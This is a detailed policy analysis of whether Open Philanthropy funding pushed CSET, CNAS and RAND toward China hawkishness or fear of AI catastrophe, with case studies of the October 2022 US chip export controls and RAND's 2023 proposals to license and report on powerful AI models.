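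One of the four is less one-sided than it looks, because Khan also asked the Senate to look for ways of working with China to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom". Davis called this paradoxical, but a country can keep a rival from making advanced chips and still talk to it about testing dangerous systems. The chip restrictions may make those talks harder.

### CSET's other work

The rest of CSET's output is less hawkish. One of its policy briefs starts from the premise that AI has become a focus of competition among great powers, and CSET describes it as considering "alternative paths toward AI safety and security". The brief deals with military balance and the character of war, not extinction, so it counts as neither China hawkishness nor fear of AI catastrophe.

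A 2021 CSET data brief also counts as neither. CSET used a map that groups scientific papers into clusters to find which country led in each. At a fine level of detail, the United States and China together led in almost two-thirds of the research output, and the rest of the world led in more than a third. At a coarser level, only the United States and China appeared as leaders. So whether science looks like a two-country contest depends partly on how large the categories are. This doesn't show that Chinese AI is weak, but it makes it harder to say simply who is ahead.

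Much of what CSET lists under China is translations, including a party and state strategy on domestic innovation and a Chinese research firm's analysis of the country's AI industry. Translations contain no policy recommendations, so they can't be included in the count. Six of the eight CSET items counted are hawkish, but that sample is largely policy papers, and CSET publishes a great deal else.

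*The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, a Foreign Affairs article by Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan, discusses the 2022 controls. Two of the three were CSET analysts, so the article is evidence that CSET staff were willing to question a policy their former colleagues had championed. It is not in the count, because people who doubt that a control works may want to drop it, tighten it or add to it.

The only later CSET publication in the sample is its reply to the 2025 request for advice, which makes twelve recommendations. Those on China include allied export controls to reduce China's access to essential AI components, and a task force under the Director of National Intelligence to watch for technology transfers. The reply therefore counts as a yes on the first question, although CSET also asked the government to "rigorously evaluate" whether the controls still worked.

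CSET's recommendations do not focus on AI catastrophe. One of the twelve concerns biological weapons and other biological risks, and the summary doesn't mention extinction. The remaining advice on risk would please many of the people who told Politico that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers. CSET wanted ways for the public to seek redress for harm, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting AI incidents. It also wanted the government to watch mergers in the AI industry and promote open models, which outsiders can download and adapt. Raji had feared that the network's favoured policies would entrench a few large firms, and these measures are meant to do the opposite.

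### RAND's papers on agreements and AGI

All four RAND items date from 2025 and 2026. The most technical, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. These are ways to check that other parties are keeping their promises, as inspectors do under a nuclear treaty. An analyst who simply wanted America to win would have little reason to work on this, because an international agreement would also bind American developers. The paper therefore gets a no on the first question. It gets a weak yes on the second, because people who want international rules for the largest AI systems usually think those systems could be very dangerous, but a treaty could also be about the military balance.

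*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, RAND's 2025 paper on AGI, also counts as catastrophe without hawkishness, since it argues that Washington and Beijing will need to cooperate against rogue groups with new weapons of mass destruction. So does the 2026 interview in which Matan Chorev warned that a failure to prepare could be catastrophic for humanity, which is the closest any item in the sample comes to the language of existential risk. But analysts who study AGI are likely to discuss catastrophe, so these two items may reflect RAND's choice of topic more than its conclusions.

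RAND's *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) counts as neither China hawkishness nor fear of AI catastrophe. Countries compete for the electricity that AI requires, but building power stations does not hold a rival back.

The energy and verification papers come from the same RAND centre and carry the same funding note. In it, RAND states that the centre started the work independently and paid for it with RAND's operating income and gifts from supporters, ten of whom it names. It adds that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The ten are less varied than their number suggests, since they include Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and others, such as Founders Pledge and Longview, also have close ties to effective altruism. Still, the centre used the same mix of gifts to write about both international agreements and electricity within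 a few months. If the donors had a preferred message, it is hard to find in the energy paper.

The RAND text that best fits both charges, China hawkishness and fear of AI catastrophe, is an unpublished draft that Amodei credited for his proposal to keep democracies ahead in AI. If RAND's analysts had published that proposal in the same form, it would probably belong under both headings. A think tank may also have influence through papers it circulates privately.

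### CNAS before and after the large grants

CNAS was writing about holding back Chinese technology before the foundation gave it much money. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* appeared in April 2020, the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, and used the chip industry as its main example. It called on leading democracies to rethink high-end technology exports "to prevail in the competition with China". The foundation's AI grants to CNAS were small until July 2022.

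This is good evidence that a Washington think tank could reach the hawkish position on chips without a push from effective altruists. The idea of a technological contest with China was older still. Transformer describes a 2017 article, published before CSET existed and sponsored by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that presented the contest as at least as important as the space race.

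A later CNAS report urged Washington both to slow China's progress in military AI and to negotiate on reducing risks, according to Wang's *China's military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*. The researchers expected most changes from military AI to be incremental and narrow, although some could be revolutionary. The report counts as urging measures against China, but not as treating AI catastrophe as a main danger, because the danger it describes is war between two states.

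The two most recent CNAS items differ sharply in tone. In June 2026, CNAS researchers called Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat" to national security and noted that at least seven Chinese developers offered powerful models for anyone to download (The Washington Times, 2026). The count excludes that report because the coding depends on the measures authors propose, not on how threatening they consider China. The same year, before President Trump's visit to China, CNAS published a commentary urging him to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI (CNAS, 2026), which is coded as neither China hawkishness nor fear of AI catastrophe.

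### One classification in full

CNAS's March 2025 reply to the request for an AI Action Plan is the hardest item in the sample to classify. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) makes 17 recommendations under five themes. Eight CNAS researchers contributed, including Scharre and Michael Depp, who worked on a CNAS project called AI Safety and Stability.

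They begin by calling American "AI dominance" crucial to national security and the economy, and warn that China is working hard to close the gap. One theme, "Protect America's AI Edge", includes better export controls to keep leading chips from adversaries and stronger security at AI laboratories to prevent theft. The first question is whether they urge holding China back, and either the aim or the export controls would be enough for a yes. Under another theme, they recommend regular talks with China about AI security through a joint working group, but that does not change the answer.

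The second question is harder. Four recommendations concern biology. One asks for better screening by companies that make DNA to order or run laboratory experiments remotely for customers, so that they can spot dangerous requests. Another asks for research on technical safeguards to prevent advanced AI from helping terrorists and other "non-state actors" develop biological weapons. Four more recommendations, under a theme on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, ask the government to build its capacity to understand emerging risks and to promote research on making these models robust and reliable. Together the two themes contain

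(4 + 4) ÷ 17 = 47%

of the recommendations. The theme that contains export controls has three out of 17, or 18%.

Chilukuri and colleagues use the language of competition in titling their biology theme "Secure American AI-Bio Leadership", and their introduction complains about regulatory burdens. They don't mention extinction or a system escaping control in any of their 17 recommendations. But this report's definition of AI catastrophe includes mass-casualty harm, and safeguards against AI-aided weapons appear under one of the paper's five main headings. The paper is therefore classified here as concerned with both competition and catastrophe.

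Someone who counted only loss of control as catastrophe would move this document into the hawkish cell. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state that fears AI-aided biological weapons may require safeguards purely to protect itself, and these will protect other countries too. CNAS's researchers could likewise recommend much of a safety agenda without appealing to humanity's survival.

The reply partly supports the complaint that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. It recommends nothing on biased software, copyright or lost jobs. Yet IFP found that around 95% of the individuals who answered the same request wrote about AI and copyright, many of them worried about artists. A national security think tank would probably ignore copyright whoever funded it, and CSET's reply, which covers whistleblowers and channels for redress, shows that a heavily funded one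 could address some other present harms.

### The sixteen publications together

| | AI catastrophe is a main danger | AI catastrophe is not a main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Urges holding China back** | **1:** Chilukuri and colleagues (CNAS), on the AI Action Plan | **8:** Khan (CSET), on photolithography; Khan and Flynn (CSET), on chip equipment; CSET, on hardware chokepoints; CSET, on supply chains; CSET, on keeping production at home; CSET, on the AI Action Plan; CNAS, on technonationalism; CNAS on military AI, as reported by Wang |
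| **Does not urge holding China back** | **3:** RAND, on verification; RAND on AGI and US-China incentives; RAND's interview with Chorev | **4:** CSET, on safety among great powers; CSET, on research output; RAND, on energy; CNAS, on talks with Xi |

Nine of the sixteen publications urge holding China back, and four treat catastrophe as a main danger. The close calls change these totals little. Without Barbe and Hunt's paper and the CNAS report on military AI, the hawkish total would be seven. Counting CSET's single recommendation on biological risk would raise the catastrophe total to five, and excluding the RAND verification paper would lower it to three.

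Narrowing the definition to extinction or loss of human control makes more difference. It would exclude the CNAS reply and RAND's paper on AGI, whose clearest example is rogue groups with weapons. At most two of the sixteen would remain, the verification paper and Chorev's interview. This gives little support to the doom charge in its original form. The funded analysts in the sample wrote about AI and mass-casualty weapons, but they seldom, if ever, made extinction or loss of control their main subject.

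Several well-known publications are not in the sample. In 2024 RAND published a test in which teams planned a mock biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The test addressed a catastrophic risk, but its result was reassuring, at least for the chatbots of the time. Scharre has disputed the idea that military competition in AI is an arms race, which weakens the charge of hawkishness. CNAS researchers have also published a primer on AI catastrophes and proposals for security features that would let governments control how people use advanced chips. Including all of these would make CNAS look more concerned with catastrophe than the table suggests, and would make both CNAS and RAND look more varied.

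### Changes over time, and dependence on the funder

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 happens to divide the sample into two equal halves.

| Think tank | Period | Publications | Urge holding China back | Treat catastrophe as a main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before ChatGPT | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| CSET | After | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CNAS | Before ChatGPT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CNAS | After | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| RAND | Before ChatGPT | 0 | – | – |
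| RAND | After | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Hawkish publications fell from six out of eight before ChatGPT to three out of eight afterwards, while those on catastrophe rose from none to four. The apparent decline in hawkishness comes entirely from the addition of RAND, which appears only in the second period. Without RAND, the hawkish share is 75% in both periods, at six out of eight before ChatGPT and three out of four afterwards.

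RAND also accounts for three of the four cases behind the rise in concern about catastrophe. If the doom charge were right, warnings of catastrophe should have followed the grants and come before ChatGPT made them common. CSET had most of its money by August 2021, but none of its seven earlier publications in the sample treats catastrophe as a main danger. RAND's warnings did follow its first gift, in April 2023, but by then such warnings were common. The sample can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of ChatGPT.

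CSET depends most on the foundation and RAND least, with CNAS probably in between. None of the eight CSET publications treats AI catastrophe as a main danger, compared with one of four from CNAS and three of four from RAND. If the money had spread fear of catastrophe, the order should be the reverse.

The publications fit the charge of hawkishness better. Six of CSET's eight and three of CNAS's four recommend holding China back, but none of RAND's do. This is what we would expect if the foundation's money had encouraged hawkishness, but CNAS published its 2020 paper before the money could have had much effect there, and most of CSET's six come from one research programme on chips. CSET, which was set up partly to study Chinese technology, would also probably publish more about China than RAND, which is now studying AGI.

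RAND's place at the bottom is a little misleading, because at least three of its four items come from the division that Open Philanthropy supports. If that division's researchers depend on the foundation's money nearly as much as CSET's analysts do, RAND's three publications on catastrophe are stronger evidence that the money pushed think tanks toward fear of AI catastrophe. But dependence would then not explain why CSET, with the same funder, wrote so differently. Open Philanthropy says it has no institutional view on AI and that its grantees "often disagree" about it. The sample is consistent with that, since the foundation funded work both on keeping China dependent on foreign chips and on how Washington and Beijing might reach an agreement that each could verify.

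## A case study of the 2022 chip export controls

CSET's analysts had been urging limits on China's chip industry for nearly three years when the US Commerce Department imposed them on 7 October 2022. By then, several of those analysts were working in the White House. No other policy gives as much support to the charge that effective-altruist money made think tanks more hawkish on China, and enough officials have since described how they made the decision that readers can follow it step by step.

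### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing at the Commerce Department, set out the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule requires a licence to send China any chip above a set performance threshold, or a computer containing one, and the bureau reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse them. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with certain American software, technology or equipment, so Nvidia could not avoid it by shipping directly from Taiwan, where a contractor makes its chips.

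The other half of the rule concerns China's ability to make advanced chips itself. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chipmaking equipment there. They also need one for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they know it will help a factory in China make advanced chips. American citizens and companies need a licence to support such production even when the goods are foreign. Licence applications to supply the most powerful Chinese supercomputers face the same presumption of denial. The rule also cut off 28 Chinese organisations already on the bureau's blacklist, including seven national supercomputing centres, from more foreign-made goods.

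Sheehan (2022) judged in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rule largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the rule the most expansive export control action in decades. The bureau acted without allies and without consulting the public first. It cited urgency, invited comments until December, and promised to replace its controls with joint ones if other countries adopted them.

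### How the administration reached the decision

The fullest account is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The following sequence comes from that account and the public record.

1. Around the time of the presidential transition, Biden's incoming technology staff received instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment.
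2. In 2021 Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan, Jason Matheny and Chris McGuire took posts in the White House. With backing from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips and to goods made abroad.
3. By early 2022 President Biden had signed off. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands moved slowly, and Nvidia was about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100.
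4. In August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China sent warships around the island and fired missiles into the sea nearby. That month officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell China its two best AI chips.
5. On 16 September Sullivan announced a new doctrine of keeping the largest possible technological lead. The rule followed three weeks later.
6. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to impose controls of their own.

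The order of events shows that neither the Taiwan crisis nor ChatGPT prompted the rule. The crisis came after Biden's approval, though a former official told The Wire China that it made steps already under way more urgent. ChatGPT came out a month after the rule.

The sequence also supports much of what Jacob Davis, who criticized the controls in Jacobin, inferred from careers and speeches. Officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls and secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at CSIS, considered CSET and the National Security Commission on AI the two most influential institutions outside government.

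In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, Buchanan said that a small group arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied almost everyone else. Buchanan said working out the theory was easier than putting it into practice, because many of the group had written about it in 2019 and 2020. CSET employed several of them in those years, so this is a participant's testimony that ideas developed with the foundation's money went into the policy.

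These accounts fall short of supporting Jacobin's claim that CSET "carefully directed" the controls, because none describes the centre or its donor telling officials what to do. The former analysts needed the president's approval, Sullivan's support and the cooperation of four departments. They could still have carried CSET's programme into government without any instruction, and comparing the programme with the rule would test this.

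### Where the rule followed CSET's proposals

CSET's most detailed plan was *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a January 2021 brief that Khan wrote shortly before he joined the National Security Council. The table compares the rule with that brief and with Khan and Flynn's April 2020 paper. The figure for the rule's factory threshold comes from CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

| Issue | CSET's proposals | The October 2022 rule |
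|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Presume denial | Presume denial, except for factories that American or allied companies own |
| Chip generations to block | Photolithography machines able to make features of 45 nanometres or smaller | Factories making chips at about 14 or 16 nanometres or smaller |
| AI chips for ordinary Chinese companies | Broadly permit for peaceful commercial use | Presume denial above the performance threshold |
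| Chinese military, surveillance and supercomputing users | Targeted controls | The general ban, with extra limits on 28 organisations |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Control listed as an option | Control adopted |
| Allies | Act jointly, and avoid acting alone when buyers have other suppliers | Acted alone, with allies following later |

The rule took its controls on chipmaking equipment almost directly from the proposals but made them milder. Khan and Flynn expected Chinese factories to face closure under their version as their machines for 45-nanometre and smaller chips wore out. They calculated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%. The 2022 rule left most older factories alone.

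The rule's chip restrictions went well beyond anything in the two papers. Khan and Flynn wanted sales to continue because they thought China would have less need to make its own chips if it could buy foreign ones. Blocking both chips and machines gives Chinese manufacturers a captive market. Khan helped design the Biden controls, according to The Wire China, so he either changed his mind after January 2021 or accepted a policy that others preferred. Not all of his colleagues had shared his caution. Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 that Washington should stop worrying about data and concentrate on computing power, and he told ChinaTalk that his view of the controls was "always maximalist".

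Someone who had read only CSET's briefs in 2021 would have predicted the equipment controls but not the chip ban, the part that most surprised the industry. Doug O'Laughlin, the president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, called it "a strangling". This weakens the idea that CSET had prepared the policy and its alumni merely carried it out. It also means CSET's alumni were more hawkish in office than its publications had been.

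### What earlier governments had already done

The bureau's account of the 28 blacklisted organisations begins in February 2015, four years before CSET opened. The Obama administration restricted sales to four of them that month because it believed their supercomputers were used for nuclear weapons work. The Trump administration blacklisted five more in June 2019 for building very fast computers with military ties, and the Biden administration added another seven in April 2021. The 2022 rule repeats at length a worry about Chinese supercomputers and nuclear weapons that was already an established government position.

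The legal and practical tools came largely from President Trump's first term. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and the bureau cited it as the authority for the 2022 rule. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War, recounts how the administration barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American products because it had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the campaign against the next target, Huawei, as more sustained and aimed at keeping the company's equipment out of the world's 5G networks.

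Officials learned a technique from their campaign against Huawei. In 2019 the Commerce Department required licences for sales to the company, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods that never passed through the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the department turned to an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American inputs or know-how. This let it stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying Huawei. The 2022 rule extended the provision from one company to a whole country.

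Trump's officials also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced photolithography machines. Khan and Flynn wrote in April 2020 that the Dutch government had recently declined to renew the export licence for the machines, and praised the decision as a first step in the approach they favoured. The most important single restriction on chipmaking equipment therefore came before their paper, though CSET had published its first brief on photolithography in December 2019. McGuire, who later helped write the Biden controls, told The Wire China that his circle had spotted the chokepoint and that Trump's team had shown that Washington had "the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

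### The commission and Sullivan's doctrine

McGuire was then leading research at Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up. Its 2021 report recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. An official body that effective altruists did not fund was therefore promoting the same policy.

The commission was not entirely separate from CSET, however, because Matheny was a member. Without CSET, the commission would still have had Schmidt, its staff and its mandate, and it probably would still have made a recommendation on chips, since McGuire credits Trump's measures with showing what was possible. It is harder to guess how much of the commission's detailed reasoning came from Matheny.

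The White House then moved beyond the commission's goal of staying two generations ahead in chips. In his September 2022 speech, quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Sullivan said the government had to revisit its old premise of keeping only "relative" advantages in key technologies, and that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. He named computing, biotechnology and clean technology as fields where leadership was a national security imperative, so his doctrine covered much more than AI.

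Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow and told his staff to use a scalpel, but four people recalled him saying "Go for the jugular" about competition with China in general. Neither remark has an obvious connection to a theory about AI. Sullivan's case is harder to judge. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, claims that former CSET officials heavily influenced his thinking about China and technology. It cites no document or witness for this, but the claim fits Buchanan's recollection that Sullivan listened to the group. If the claim is true, the network partly shaped Sullivan's doctrine, so the doctrine isn't an entirely separate cause. But Sullivan had appointed or backed these people himself, which he probably would not have done if he had no interest in a technological contest with China.

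### Reasons on the record

The bureau gave three main reasons for the rule: China's military modernisation, its development of weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. AI appears under all three. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its citizens. It also noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its statement of reasons contains nothing about AI escaping human control, causing an accident or threatening humanity.

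That silence is weak evidence, as it was in CSET's papers, because the bureau had to justify the rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy. The participants' later statements, made when they had no regulation to defend in court, are better evidence.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that the group had cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking before it considered very powerful AI. He did not rule out powerful AI as a further reason, and his own conviction clearly came from AI research. He dated it to between 2018 and 2020, and gave most weight to a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. That paper described scaling laws, the regular pattern by which AI systems improve as developers use more computing power. If progress depends on computing power, whoever controls the chips can influence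 how fast a rival advances.

Buchanan drew a conclusion about national competition from this. So did Sullivan, who told The Wire China in 2025 that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. Transformer says concern about AGI partly drove the Biden policy, but it describes a fear of Chinese dominance that spread among officials mainly after ChatGPT, when the first rule was already in force.

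The Cairo Review draws a more direct line from AI safety to the controls, arguing that people working on AI alignment developed compute governance to prevent misuse, and that in 2021 and 2022 the target narrowed from misuse in general to China. The dates do not fit well, since CSET's first chip brief was already about China in December 2019. The essay is more convincing on where the idea came from than on how its purpose changed. Researchers who worried about AI safety did much to popularise the view that the way to control AI is through computing power, but officials could act on that view for their own reasons.

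Effective altruists' reaction to the rule is also evidence against the idea that it was planned to reduce existential risk. The forum post *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* noted the policy's obvious links to the movement, then asked basic questions, such as when Chinese AI might catch up and whether allies would join. Muehlhauser, at the foundation, still saw both pros and cons six months later. People who had arranged the controls as a safety measure would presumably have had a detailed argument for them.

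Matheny remains a possible exception, since his early writing on extinction makes it plausible that he saw the controls as a way to keep dangerous AI in fewer hands. He left the White House after Biden approved the plan and four months before the bureau published it, and none of his recorded statements about the rule establish his motive.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, called the official military explanation "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the real aim is economic, because the Chinese army will get the chips it needs whatever Washington does. If he is right, the motive was commercial rivalry, which is even further from fear of AI catastrophe than the military explanation is.

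### Would controls have come anyway?

Washington was already divided over restricting exports of chipmaking equipment in 2020. Layton (2020), in *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, sorted the participants into those who wanted no restrictions, those who wanted a balance and those who wanted to decouple American technology from China's. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, rejected unilateral controls and recommended joint ones with like-minded countries. CNAS called on democracies to rethink their exports. CSIS warned in *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China.

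Because opinion was so divided, a determined group inside the White House could affect the outcome. Its influence probably varied across parts of the policy.

Blacklisting supercomputing centres and particular companies would have continued, since three successive administrations had done it. Some tightening on chipmaking equipment was also likely under almost any president after 2020. Trump's officials had started it, the commission recommended it, and Republicans in Congress complained that Biden's controls were too weak. It is less certain that another team would have acted before Japan and the Netherlands agreed. American equipment makers lobbied hard against being put at a disadvantage, and a more cautious White House might have waited.

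Buchanan, Khan and their colleagues probably influenced the near-total ban on top AI chips more than any other part of the controls. CSET had not recommended such a ban in either of its main papers, few people in government were thinking about AI computing power in 2021, and the ban surprised Nvidia. Buchanan was proud of having acted "before the whole world woke up". After ChatGPT, many officials would have seen the same opportunity, so without this group a chip ban might have come a year or two later, perhaps with a different threshold. That delay would have let Chinese companies buy H100s freely at the start of the AI boom.

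By 2023 the policy no longer depended on them. When the administration revised the rule that year, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip much like one it was already selling in China. According to a person who spoke to The Wire China, the White House and the Defense, Energy and State Departments overruled Commerce. Those three departments had their own reasons to be strict.

The foundation's share of the credit or blame is smaller than the group's. Chhabra had his views on China before CSET existed. McGuire came from a commission funded by Congress. Buchanan says AI research persuaded him, partly before CSET opened, though the centre gave him a base for his writing. The foundation's contribution is clearest in Khan's case. CSET paid him to spend about two years learning which machines China could not replace, knowledge few others could have supplied in 2021, and then the White House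 hired him.

### What the controls did

Gaps in the first rule let Nvidia adapt its best chips to fall just outside the limits and sell them in China as the A800 and H800, until the bureau banned those too in October 2023. According to CSIS, the bureau relied too heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. CSIS says the bureau also underestimated how far a developer could get by using many weaker chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, with hindsight, he would have started with the 2023 measure, which is based on a chip's performance per unit of area.

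Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%, which implies that its sales elsewhere grew about fivefold. The first rule also did little damage to the chip market as a whole. A specialist told The Wire China in an interview that the chips it covered made up about one percent of global chip sales.

The equipment controls disappointed their designers more. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, well beyond what the rule was meant to allow. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out to Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls. Companies could still sell to an unlisted factory, even one across the street from a factory the bureau had listed. Yet *Hard Then, Harder Now* also cites reports that Chinese factories are short of equipment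 and that many of the chips they make do not work. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, estimated that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. He had a political interest in a low estimate because it made American policy look effective.

Davis argued that the controls had failed, and The Cairo Review makes the same case from later evidence. It cites the strong models that DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025, chip industry losses that it puts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China's retaliatory limits on rare earths and other minerals. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls could not keep China from building good models, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as it wanted. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that DeepSeek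 might have become a closer competitor with unrestricted access to chips, though Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for the controls.

The Cold War comparison suggests that the chip controls will have a modest effect. Western controls on the Soviet Union leaked through smuggling, espionage and third countries, but a Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that they had helped give America a lead of two to five years in electronics. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts a smaller effect this time, because Chinese firms are much better than Soviet ones were at using foreign technology, and because the list of controlled goods tends to grow until allies resent it. The Biden administration expanded its controls in 2023 and again in 2024, before the Trump administration began trading some of them away.

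A delay of a few years would be valuable to someone who wants time to make AI safe, unless it also ended cooperation on safety. An essay in the Cairo Review says that American policy has blocked any international agreement on AI safety that includes China. But in November 2024, two years after the first rule, the American and Chinese presidents issued a statement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so some agreement was still possible. In February 2025 the essay's author attended a closed meeting in Paris at which China presented its new network of AI safety organisations.

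## A case study of the 2023 proposals to license and report on powerful AI

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a family of policy groups that eBay's founder set up. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. This episode is the strongest support for the charge that effective-altruist money spread fear of AI catastrophe, because it connects a funded think tank to Congress and then to a president's order.

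### The licensing plan

Alstott told the recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. Drafts are ordinarily kept private for that reason, but Alstott had already given this one to people who help write laws. RAND reviews its research publications for quality before release, and a document that was not one of those publications would not have had to pass the review.

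Open Philanthropy made a large gift to RAND in the same month. The timing doesn't show that the money produced the plan, because 40 staff had seen a detailed proposal by 19 April and work on it had probably begun before the gift arrived. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had also told a Senate committee on 8 March that AI was a special problem for national security because commercial companies were developing it outside the usual security frameworks (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the network's sharpest critics, testified beside him (U.S. Senate 2023) and later told Politico that the extinction scenarios were science fiction.

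On the day of Alstott's email, RAND's Matheny publicly called for licensing, telling a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, "I think we need a licensing regime", MeriTalk reported. He wanted it so that defence agencies and others could keep pace with the technology, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds asked the witnesses about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. All three witnesses, including Matheny, said a pause would be neither practicable nor militarily advisable, Defense Daily reported. Matheny was not asking Congress to stop AI, though someone can fear extinction and still think a pause unworkable.

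### How the scheme would have worked

Matheny and Alstott filled in the details over the next five months. In June, Matheny told the House Science Committee that companies should have to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) and 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

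He made the case to a wider public that August in The Washington Post's *Here's a simple way to regulate powerful AI models* (2023). According to the summary in GlobeSt (2023), he argued that a regulator could track and license large concentrations of advanced chips because so few organisations can afford thousands of them. He gave the example of LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked online and the company could not get back.

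In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) presented the fullest version of these proposals to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Under his version, a company building a very powerful model would have faced controls at each stage.

1. The owner of a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips reports it to the government, secures it, and checks the identity of any customer ordering a very large computation.
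2. A developer planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations assesses the risks before it starts, and protects the model and its code from theft.
3. Independent assessors test the model at regular intervals during training.
4. They review it again before release, and the government can hold back a model that is not safe enough until the developer fixes the problem.

Alstott compared the last steps to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He did not use the word "licence" in this testimony, but requiring a developer to get government approval before releasing a product amounts to licensing. The threshold was several times the computing power used to train any model existing at the time, so the rules for developers would not have applied to anyone at first.

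The licensing idea had supporters with other interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed it before the Senate on 16 May, and Josh Wallin of CNAS said the hearing showed the need for a useful regulatory regime (CNAS 2023). Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put licences into their legislative framework. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny joined Anthropic's oversight trust in September, so it is harder to argue that he supported licensing for Anthropic's benefit when one of its founders had publicly rejected the policy.

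### What the witnesses feared

Alstott's main argument on 19 September concerned biological weapons. He told the senators that existing AI could help terrorists plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics, and that without safeguards a lone actor would eventually be able to kill millions. When Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked about the danger, he said RAND was still assessing how large it was. RAND had not finished an experiment comparing teams with and without AI, and he could not comment on interim results. His prepared statement was therefore more confident than his evidence justified. The results RAND published in 2024 were reassuring about the chatbots of the time.

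Apart from that experiment, he argued that someone who learns how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material, whereas infected human cells make more of a virus themselves. He concluded that information was the last barrier to a pandemic weapon and that AI was lowering it.

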